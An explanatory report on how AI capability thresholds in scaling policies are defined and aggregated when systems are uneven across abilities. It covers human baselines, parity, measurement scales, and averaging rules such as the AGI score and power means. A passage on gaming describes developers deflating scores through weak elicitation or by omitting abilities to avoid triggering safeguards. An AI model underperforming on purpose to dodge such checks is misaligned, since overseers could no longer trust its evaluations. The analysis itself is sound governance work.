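# Setting AI capability thresholds when systems are better than humans at some things and worse at others

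## What a capability threshold is and why uneven ability makes it hard to set

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that should trigger safeguards, reporting or a halt once a system reaches it. AI developers set these thresholds in scaling policies (also called frontier safety frameworks), which link each threshold to the safeguards it calls for, and legislators have begun to write similar ideas into law. Many thresholds compare the system with people. For example, a developer may commit to act once a model can replace a research engineer or stand in for a rare specialist. This comparison is hard to make because a system in 2026 can be better than nearly everyone at one thing and worse than an ordinary adult at another, and there is no agreed unit for weighing its strengths against its weaknesses. The comparison therefore requires an aggregation rule, which turns several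 abilities into one number or one yes-or-no verdict, and different rules produce different verdicts on the same system.

### How scaling policies work

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. That version defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. GovAI also says such policies served as a foundation for laws including California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. By April 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had their own frameworks, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

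Capability thresholds work as if-then rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of danger (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research) and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys the model. If a model reaches Critical, the safeguards must already be in place during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what they are. The High threshold for AI research is defined by comparison with a person. A model meets it when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against how those researchers worked in 2024. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added another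 kind, tracked capability levels, in some domains.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the upper tier, the Critical threshold, for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation required stronger safeguards. Two weeks before the announcement, OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and begun to rewrite its safety rules, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported.

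Anthropic has made the link between reaching a threshold and acting on it less strict. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a three-column table listing each threshold, what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and what the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also remains free to pause for its own reasons. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that at the end of November 2026 it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

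Deciding whether the "if" has been met has also been difficult. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out the research threshold it then used required assessments "more subjective than we would like". By November, it had judged a newer research threshold met based on models it expected to build, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Even so, comparison with people is becoming more common. OpenAI has called for limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

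### An uneven profile

Evaluators' tests produce an ability profile, a list of scores on separate abilities, whereas a threshold presumes a single level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measured how coding agents speed up the company's own research and where their performance remains uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives the main figures. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. They completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. A human engineer with this record would be a puzzling colleague, dependable at watching experiments but unable to finish most of the harder coding. The wording of OpenAI's threshold leaves open whether the agents' success at the checks makes up for their failures at coding, and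 so whether they amount to a mid-career engineer as an assistant.

The spread is even wider outside the laboratory. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. Frontier models match or exceed people on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics, while robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks. Margondai and her co-authors warn that scores are not comparable across benchmarks. Each score is a share of a particular list of tasks, and a harder or easier list would have produced a different share.

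AI systems' strengths and weaknesses relative to people also change over time. On several tests, people led by a wide margin when the test was released, but agents have since closed much of the gap. A threshold designed around the weaknesses of one year's models may therefore fit the next year's models badly.

### Human-level compared with whom

Even for a single ability, what counts as "human-level" depends on the reference group, meaning the people with whom evaluators compare the system and the time, tools and pay those people had. The cases that Margondai and colleagues collected show how much the reference group matters, although most of the AI systems in them are a year or more out of date.

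Human performance on a test depends on who takes it and how evaluators count their answers. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, experts with PhDs in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% once the test's makers discounted mistakes that the experts themselves had identified. A model that scores 70% is therefore above or below expert level, depending on which figure the evaluator uses. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, 62% of 13,405 recorded human attempts succeeded, but essentially every puzzle was solved by at least one person. The human baseline is therefore 62% if evaluators average all attempts, and near 100% if they pool a panel's best answers.

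Whether AI systems outperform humans can depend on how much time both have. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, the best agents at the time scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours each, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Tools matter as much as time. In one study, an AI system correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and they were not allowed to use search engines or consult colleagues, as physicians normally would in a hard case. The result is a fair measure of unaided recall and reasoning, but a much weaker measure of whether the system outperforms doctors at work.

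Scaling policies use quite different reference groups. OpenAI compares its model with one mid-career engineer. Anthropic compares its models with world-leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps hundreds, in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and with large, top-tier research teams elsewhere. The policies also fix the comparison to different years. OpenAI's threshold for help with known biological and chemical threats uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, its research threshold uses the researchers of 2024, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the year keeps the bar from rising along with the systems it is meant to identify, since professionals who work with current AI get better as the AI does. But evaluators then have to recreate the working conditions of a past year, which gets harder over time.

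In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 published human baselines against a checklist they drew from measurement theory and the literature on AI testing. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm claims about differences between AI and human performance, including claims that a model is "super-human".

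*HumanVQA* (2026) audited the 101 benchmark reports in VLMEvalKit, a toolkit for testing models that handle images and text, for human baselines. A language model located the relevant passages, and one of the paper's authors checked every entry against the source. Fifty-two reports gave no human baseline. Of the 49 that did, 47 gave a numerical score and only one stated a time limit for its human participants. Time limits matter because changing the limit on RE-Bench changed whether humans or AI systems scored higher.

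Developers do not use these image benchmarks to set weapons safeguards. For the chemical and biological tests they do use, the standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lists what a report should disclose about its human baseline: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. If there is no baseline, the developer should explain why and supply another point of reference. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports. So a reader who sees "above expert level" in a model report may be unable to find out who the experts were or what resources they had.

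### When neither is better

Even if evaluators settle all that and fix one human profile as the bar, they still have to compare the system's whole profile with it. Philosophers who study value distinguish two ideas about such comparisons that people conflate in ordinary speech. Two abilities are *incommensurable* when they lack a common unit for trading gains in one against losses in the other. Two profiles are *incomparable* when neither is better, they are not equal, and no other relation ranks them.

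Profiles of incommensurable abilities can still be compared when one *dominates* the other, meaning it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. If an AI codes faster than a person and designs better experiments, we can say it is ahead on those two abilities without deciding how much coding counts relative to experiment design.

Dominance, where one side leads on every ability, settles few of the cases that matter. Suppose the AI and the human are equally likely to lead on each ability, independently of the others and with no ties. With k abilities, the chance that one of them leads on all k is 2 × (1/2)^k, which is one half for two abilities and 1 in 512 for ten. Real abilities are correlated, so the true chance is higher, especially between two models from the same family. The correlation is weaker between a model and a person, which is what it means to call the model's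 abilities uneven.

The small-improvement argument, of which Ronald de Sousa and Joseph Raz gave early versions, is meant to show that two options can be unequal even when neither is better. Suppose a laboratory head compares an AI that codes very fast with a human assistant who has better judgement about experiments, and after careful thought finds neither better overall. If the AI is then made slightly faster, it is clearly better than the original. If the original AI and the human were equal, the faster AI would also be better than the human, since whatever is better than one of two equals is better than the other. But she does not find it better than the human, because a few more lines of code an hour do not settle the comparison. The original AI and the human were therefore not equal. Since by assumption neither was better, the original AI was not better than, worse than or equal to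 the human.

Some philosophers conclude that the two are incomparable. Ruth Chang's "The Possibility of Parity" (2002) argues instead for a fourth relation, parity, in which two items are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. Her best-known example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. A very bad sculptor is clearly worse than Mozart, so those two are comparable. The sculptor could then improve in tiny steps, in sculpting alone, until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang holds that no single step like this could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Michelangelo must also be comparable with Mozart. The small-improvement argument rules out better, worse and equal, so a fourth relation must hold between them.

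John Broome's "Is Incommensurability Vagueness?" (1997) argues that "better than" is simply vague, as "bald" is. On this view, it is indeterminate, rather than false, that the faster AI is better than the human, and the small-improvement argument fails because it treats the absence of a clear yes as a no. Suppose versions of the AI are lined up from plainly worse than the human to plainly better, with a middle zone where "the AI is better" and "the human is better" are both strictly false. That zone should have blurred edges. Near the upper edge, there would be versions for which "the human is better" is false but "the AI is better" is not quite false. But Broome holds that if one claim is false and its opposite is not, the opposite is true. Those versions would then be better than the human outright, so the zone would have perfectly sharp edges after all. Broome finds this hard to believe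 of a phrase like "better than", so he takes the zone to be vague throughout.

The argument depends mostly on the step from "not false" to "true", and critics including Erik Carlson have offered counterexamples to that step. Chang has a different objection. If a man is borderline bald, we can stipulate whether he counts as bald and lose nothing, but she thinks that stipulating that Mozart is better than Michelangelo leaves a real question unanswered.

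The dispute is unresolved, and it affects how a threshold should be worded. If there is parity, "at least as good as a human expert" and "no worse than a human expert" are different bars, though they look the same. A system anywhere in the middle zone is no worse than the expert, but it is not at least as good, because it is neither better nor equal. A policy with the first wording would therefore miss a range of systems that would trigger the second. If Broome is right, both phrases are indeterminate in that zone, and the drafter may stipulate a cut-off, much as the law makes people adults on a particular birthday.

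On either view, the cautious choice is to set the trigger at the lower edge of the zone, where evaluators can no longer call the system plainly worse. Anthropic did something close to this in February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the research threshold, but said this was becoming harder to establish with confidence. Rather than rely on that judgement alone, it published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The drawback of such caution is that some systems will trigger safeguards they do not need.

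### What the numbers permit

Evaluators can avoid these puzzles by adding up the scores, but whether the sum is meaningful depends on the kind of numbers being added. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing information. An ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, records only order, so one can change the numbers in any way that preserves the order. An interval scale also records the size of differences, so one can only multiply every value by a positive constant and add another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which makes ratios meaningful, so one can only multiply by a positive constant, as in converting hours to minutes.

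Measurement theorists conclude from this that a statement is meaningful only if it stays true under every permitted rescaling. The claim that a day at 20 degrees Celsius is twice as warm as a day at 10 fails this test, because the same two days are at 68 and 50 degrees in Fahrenheit.

Now suppose an AI and a human are each scored on two abilities. Ability A is measured by tasks completed per hour, which is a ratio scale. Ability B is measured by an examiner's grade, which is ordinal.

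| | Ability A (tasks per hour) | Ability B (grade) | Sum | Sum with grade 4 relabelled as 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 9 | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| Human | 5 | 4 | 9 | 13 |

Adding up the grades puts the AI ahead by 11 to 9. But the grades only show order, so the examiner could equally write 8 instead of 4 for the higher grade. The human would then lead by 13 to 11, even though neither party's work had changed. The claim "the AI is ahead on the total" therefore fails the test.

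Even if B were measured better, the comparison of totals would still depend on the choice of units. Suppose B is a count on a ratio scale, such as sound experimental designs per week, with the same values of 2 for the AI and 4 for the human. If A is recorded per minute instead of per hour, the AI scores 0.15 on A and the human scores about 0.083. The totals are then 2.15 for the AI and about 4.083 for the human, so the human is ahead again. Adding the scores requires a common unit or a defensible exchange rate between the two units.

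Multiplication is more reliable when both scales are ratio scales. The products are 18 for the AI and 20 for the human, and switching from hours to minutes divides both by 60, which doesn't change their order. But if the grade is ordinal, the order of the products can change too. If the AI's grade is recorded as 3 instead of 2, which is still below the human's 4, the AI leads by 27 to 20.

Most benchmark results are success rates. A success rate has a true zero and meaningful ratios as a count of tasks, but as a measure of ability it may be no better than ordinal, ranking systems without showing how far apart they are. This is because going from 79% to 89% can take far more skill than going from 12% to 22%. An evaluator who averages success rates from different tests treats those steps as equal, usually without giving a reason.

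### Three kinds of rule

A *compensatory rule* lets strength on one ability make up for weakness on another. It usually triggers when a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, reaches some total t, where each x is a score and each w is its weight. If A has weight 1 and B has weight 2, losing one point on B lowers the sum as much as losing two on A, so setting the weights assumes that the two abilities can be compared on a common scale. The simple average of the rates for OpenAI's agents, 79% on run checks and 25% on inference code, is 52%, which is far from their rate on either task.

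A *conjunctive rule* triggers only when the system meets every bar on a list, while a *disjunctive rule* triggers when it meets any one of them. If the bar is 4 for each ability in the table, the AI clears it on A with 9 and misses it on B with 2, so the disjunctive rule triggers and the conjunctive rule does not. Relabelling the grades changes neither result. If grade 4 becomes 8, the bar on B also becomes 8, and the AI's 2 is still below it. Rules built from separate bars need only ordinal scales and no exchange rate between abilities, which is a large advantage when measurements are as rough as those of AI ability.

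Conjunctive and disjunctive rules have two drawbacks. First, they ignore how far a system is above or below each bar. A conjunctive rule, which triggers only when every bar is met, treats a system far above four bars and just below the fifth the same as one that fails all five. Second, their errors build up as the list of abilities gets longer. If a system truly falls short on ten abilities, and each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly showing the bar as met, a disjunctive rule, which triggers when any bar is met, gives a false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If a system truly clears all ten bars, and each test has an independent 5% chance of missing it, a conjunctive rule has the same 40% chance of failing to trigger. Drafters who know whether a false alarm or a missed trigger would be worse therefore have a reason to prefer one rule over the other.

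Scaling policies mix disjunctive and conjunctive tests, often without naming them. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments across the industry as tests of whether a model has *any* of the capabilities on a developer's list, which is disjunctive. Tests for a single danger are often conjunctive. In what the Forum calls a bottleneck assessment, experts identify the missing skills that keep an attacker from causing severe harm, and the developer can treat the risk as low if it shows that key bottlenecks would remain even with wide access to the model. This works if the bottlenecks are real, but if attackers have a route that the experts overlooked, a model can fail the test for one listed skill and still help them greatly.

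Developers also have reason to *game* any rule, that is, to change the measured result, or the product, so that the verdict changes while the ability or danger of concern does not. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list optimization pressure as one of three things that make benchmarks less useful over time, along with contamination (test questions that leak into training data) and saturation, which leading benchmarks often reach within two years. The usual worry is that developers will inflate scores, but a capability threshold also gives them a motive to deflate scores, since staying under the bar avoids the cost of safeguards. Under a conjunctive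 rule, a developer needs to keep only one score below its bar. Under a weighted sum, it can aim for a low score on whatever carries the most weight. A disjunctive rule is harder to game, though a developer can still define each bar narrowly or compare its model with an unusually strong reference group. The easiest method is weak elicitation, which means making too little effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools and further training. Weak elicitation also happens by accident. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It disclosed the gap and thought the risk of serious underestimation low, but an outsider with only the scores could not have known whether the omission was deliberate.

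## The ten-ability AGI score: averaging abilities into one number

The simplest compensatory rule is an average. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses one to measure how close a system is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as an AI that at least matches a "well-educated adult" in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. The score is the sum of up to 10 points for each of ten abilities, and a system with all 100 is an AGI. This standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests, because a full score represents someone who has mastered every tested ability, which a college degree does not guarantee. Hendrycks and colleagues offer the score as a definition, but policymakers could use it as a capability threshold by setting a total at which safeguards start.

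### Ten abilities from the study of human intelligence

The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Psychologists developed it over a century using factor analysis, a statistical method that explains the correlations among many test scores with a few underlying variables. The theory has three layers: general intelligence, or *g*, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted such tests because they wanted tasks that isolate one ability. On a more general test, a system can often use a strength to work around a weakness.

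CHC theory doesn't settle which abilities to count. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and made ten from the rest. McGrew's list treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, but the AGI score counts them as two, so long-term memory gets 20 of the 100 points. Other researchers start from different lists, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes its own taxonomy of the cognitive abilities an AGI should match.

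The published profiles cover two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that memorised methods cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
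| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Simple tasks done quickly | 3 | 3 |
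| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's middling scores mostly combine full marks on some tests with none on others. In retrieval, it earned 4 of 6 points for fluency and none of the 4 for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements). In auditory processing, it earned all 4 points for recognising speech and none for rhythm or musical judgement. Its speed points came from reading, writing and arithmetic, and it got nothing on the other seven speed tests, which include reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. Ten of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it could not handle images or sound.

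These results are old for this field. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and in November *A minimal dynamical model* still relied on the 2025 scores. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guesses that GPT-5.4 would do better when software lets it work as an agent, especially on memory, though he doubts that it would reach 100% on every ability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and prominent people in the industry declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model with many proposed tests of general intelligence. It found strong results on several, but nobody had directly evaluated Astra on others. The score of 57 therefore describes GPT-5 and is of little use for judging the systems of late 2026.

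### Equal weights are a choice

In multi-criteria decision analysis, the study of choices that depend on several criteria, the weights in a sum are exchange rates. Equal weights on these ten abilities mean that going from no hearing to an adult's hearing is worth as much as going from no reasoning to an adult's reasoning. The weights inside each ability are exchange rates too. Planning is worth 1 point of the total, the same as recognising letters and words, which a sample question tests by asking what letter is missing from "do_r".

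GPT-5's score can be anything from 0 to 100 if the weights only have to add up to 100%. Putting all the weight on mathematics gives 100, and putting it all on memory storage gives 0. Less extreme weights also change the score. Counting GPT-5's three best abilities (knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) twice raises it to 66, and counting the other seven twice instead lowers it to 50. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory but gives half the weight to sensory and motor abilities, so a system with full marks on everything else and none on those would score 50%.

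Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to prioritise breadth, and that other weights could be reasonable. Equal weights at least prevent an evaluator from tuning them to favour a particular model. But whoever draws up the list also sets weights by deciding where one ability ends and the next begins. If storage and retrieval were one ability, as on McGrew's list, GPT-5 would score 2 out of 10 on it and average 61% over nine abilities.

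Overlap between the tests changes the weights further. A system with poor vision loses points under visual processing, working memory and speed, because all three include tests with images. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which shares an author with the AGI definition, suggests that the remaining faults in reasoning may also be mostly faults of vision. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual intelligence test, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text. Vision therefore accounts for well over its nominal 10% of the total.

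None of this affects the order of the two models. GPT-5 is at least as good as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so no set of weights puts GPT-4 ahead. But the weights do affect how high each model scores, and therefore whether it reaches a threshold.

### The cap at adult level

No ability can earn more than 10 points, however far a system exceeds the reference adult. Without a limit, a pocket calculator that does sums a thousand times faster than a person could earn 1,000 points on an item worth 1. But the limit also means that the score doesn't measure progress beyond the adult level. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. GPT-6 Astra still can't earn more points for mathematics than GPT-5 did.

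This is reasonable for a definition of general intelligence, since excelling at mathematics does not make a system general. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used sources from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He found that only definitions based on task performance supported the claim, and that the psychometric approach of Hendrycks and colleagues did not.

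The cap is a more serious problem for deciding on safeguards, because danger can come from a single ability far above the human level. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as a separate question. They define "Pandemic AI", "Cyberwarfare AI" and "Recursive AI" (an AI that can do all AI research by itself) separately from AGI, and say that such systems could arrive before or after it.

Because each ability is capped at 10 points, a system reaches 100 only with full marks on all ten, which makes the definition of AGI conjunctive. Strengths can make up for weaknesses only when the bar is below 100. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90 with no long-term memory storage and would be functionally impaired by a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the profile alongside the total. Khoja forecasts when a company will release a model that scores above 95, which a system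 could do while missing almost half the points on one ability. In October 2025 he gave this a 50% chance by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay by Khoja and Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in those figures.

### One factor in people, perhaps several in machines

Psychologists can defend a single score for people because human abilities are correlated. Someone who does well on one cognitive test tends to do well on others, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one underlying factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores. It also cites a finding that general factors from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95. So the choice of tests and their exact weights matter little for people, because the resulting scores rank them in nearly the same order.

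Krakauer looked for the same pattern in AI by treating 39 language models as the people and 14 benchmarks as the tests. On the five benchmarks with the best data, all of which had scores for the same 19 models, one factor explained 90% of the variation, far more than in humans. Part of the reason is that later models are better at everything, and the share fell to 77% after he removed the time trend. Models also share much of their training data, which could make their scores rise and fall together even if no single ability causes this.

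The general factor may be weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. The later figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor.

Even the high correlations do little to justify averaging these ten abilities. The five benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, but not hearing, vision or long-term memory storage. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storage, and an ability on which every system scores the same cannot correlate with anything. A correlation across models also doesn't show whether any one model is equally good at different abilities. If every model scored twice as high in mathematics as in vision, the two scores would correlate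 perfectly and the average would still hide the gap.

### Fourati's stricter average

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average lets excellence in some abilities offset complete failure in others. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare an AI to an engine that its weakest components constrain, which is hard to square with adding up the parts. Fourati replaces the average with a power mean. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

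AGI_p = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. If a system scores 100 on one ability and 25 on another, p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, 62.5. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores, here 50. With p = −1, the result is the harmonic mean, 40. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, 25, and a threshold on the lowest score is a conjunctive rule. As p rises towards infinity, the result approaches the highest score, 100, and a threshold on the highest score is a disjunctive rule.

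Fourati prefers to average the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 rather than choose one. He calls this average the area under the curve, and he applied the method to the published profiles.

| Aggregation | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| p = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 7 | 24 |

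His 58 for GPT-5 is one point above the sum of the published profile, which doesn't affect the argument. The range of p matters much more. GPT-5 scores almost nothing when p is below zero, so including that half of the range roughly halves the result. Averaging only from 0 to 1 gives about 45.

Fourati supports GPT-5's score of 24 by noting that it is close to the model's results on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% and 18% in two configurations. GPT-4's score of 7 is likewise close to its 6% on another hard benchmark. This is weak evidence, because results on an easier set of puzzles would have been closer to the 58.

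### Why multiply rather than add

The geometric mean ranks computers in the same order whichever reference machine their results are divided by, an advantage that computer scientists debated in the 1980s. *How not to lie with statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) considered benchmark results divided in this way. Suppose computer X runs two programs in 20 and 40 seconds, and computer Y runs them in 10 and 80. Relative to X, Y takes 0.5 and 2 times as long, or 1.25 on average, so Y looks 25% slower. Relative to Y, X takes 2 and 0.5 times as long, so X looks 25% slower. The geometric mean is √(0.5 × 2) = 1 in both cases. Like a product, the geometric mean keeps the computers in the same order when the unit for one program changes, whereas in an arithmetic mean the new unit changes how much that program counts.

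Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". Computer X runs both programs in 60 seconds and Y takes 90, but the geometric mean doesn't show that X is faster. When the two programs are weighted 60% and 40%, it ranks Y as the fastest of three computers, although Y is the slowest. Smith advised adding up the actual times before dividing by a reference machine's time.

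The well-educated adult in the AGI score corresponds to the reference machine. Smith's objection is weaker here because ten mental abilities have no obvious counterpart to total running time. That favours the geometric mean, but only if each ability is measured on a ratio scale, which shares of passed tests may not provide. With the geometric mean, changing the reference adult does not change the order of systems, but it can change which ones meet a fixed threshold. If evaluators chose an adult who was better at mathematics, every system's score would fall by the same proportion (leaving the cap aside), and some systems would drop below a threshold they had previously met.

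### What a zero does

A geometric mean is zero if any of the scores is zero, and GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage. Fourati gets 16 only because he replaces zeros with one-millionth, which he describes as "a minimal detectable competence or a noise floor". Recomputing the mean from the published profile shows that the result depends heavily on that number.

| Score for memory storage, as a share of full marks | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
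|---|---|---|
| 0, with no floor | 0% | 57% |
| One in a million | 15% | 57% |
| One in a thousand | 31% | 57% |
| One in a hundred | 39% | 57% |
| 10% | 49% | 58% |
| 30% | 54% | 60% |

The first three rows differ only in the floor, the number that replaces GPT-5's score of zero. With ten abilities, a floor ten times as high raises the overall score by about a quarter. The tests provide no basis for choosing among these floors, because Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points, and one point is 10% of an ability. The floor also makes the overall score depend on units again. Fourati's formula uses scores out of 100, and a floor of 0.000001 on that scale would give about 10%. He reports 16, which fits the same floor on a scale from 0 to 1.

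Whether an ability scores zero also depends on how finely the list divides the abilities. If storage and retrieval were one ability, GPT-5 would have no zeros and its geometric mean would be 54%. In an appendix, Fourati instead takes geometric means within each ability, where GPT-5 has many more zeros. Its auditory processing score falls from 60% to almost zero, and its reasoning score from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if each test counts equally.

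Under this rule, the easiest way to raise the score is to reach minimal competence on whichever ability is at zero. Fourati simulated a model identical to GPT-5 except for a 30% score on memory storage. The overall score rose sharply, which Fourati presented as a sign that modest improvements in the weakest ability can greatly improve a system's overall coherence. The same arithmetic can be read less favourably, since a system with full marks on the other nine abilities and nothing on storage would score 25%, while GPT-5 with a single point for storage would score 49%.

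Earning that point might require little change to the model. The storage tests include recalling a shopping list or an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day, and a developer could try to pass them with a file of notes that the system looks up. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds like this "capability contortions" and distinguish them from real learning. But people grade the tests by hand and may disagree, so whether a file of notes earns the point could depend on the grader.

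A developer could exploit this sensitivity to low scores to avoid a trigger. If safeguards started at a geometric mean of 50%, a company could leave long-term memory out of its product and score at most 25%, however capable the system was otherwise. The same omission would lower the plain average by at most 10 points. Fourati's measure helps guard against exaggerated claims by making it harder to call a system AGI too early, but as a trigger for safeguards it would exempt more systems than the plain average would. A veto, which denies the label AGI to any system below a set minimum on one ability, would have the same drawback if used as a trigger, though its minimum would at least be explicit.

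## Voting and sorting rules applied to an ability profile

An average of ten abilities is meaningless if their scales are only ordinal. Evaluators can still define a trigger by setting a bar for each ability and deciding which combinations of passes call for safeguards. This resembles a vote with the abilities as voters, and it has some of the same weaknesses.

### Choosing which combinations suffice

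A sensible trigger respects dominance, meaning that if one profile triggers safeguards, so does any profile that is at least as good on every ability. With one bar per ability, the drafters only have to choose which combinations of passed bars suffice. If a combination suffices, every larger combination that contains it must suffice too. For two abilities, A and B, this allows six rules: always trigger, never trigger, trigger on A, trigger on B, trigger on both, or trigger on either. Leaving aside "always" and "never", the strictest rule for any number of abilities is the conjunctive one, which requires passing every bar, and the loosest is the disjunctive one, which requires passing at least one.

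There are 168 rules in between for four abilities and more than 2.4 trillion for seven, according to *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023).

Drafters who care about several levels of an ability can apply the same idea, but they need more than one bar for that ability. They can write any rule that respects dominance as a list of minimal profiles, and a system triggers the rule if it is at least as good as one of those profiles on every ability. *A theoretical look at ELECTRE TRI-nB and related sorting models* (2020) analyses methods that use several boundary profiles in this way. Drafters can also write an average with a cut-off as such a list, though the list changes whenever someone relabels the grades.

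### Sorting against a boundary: MR-Sort and ELECTRE TRI

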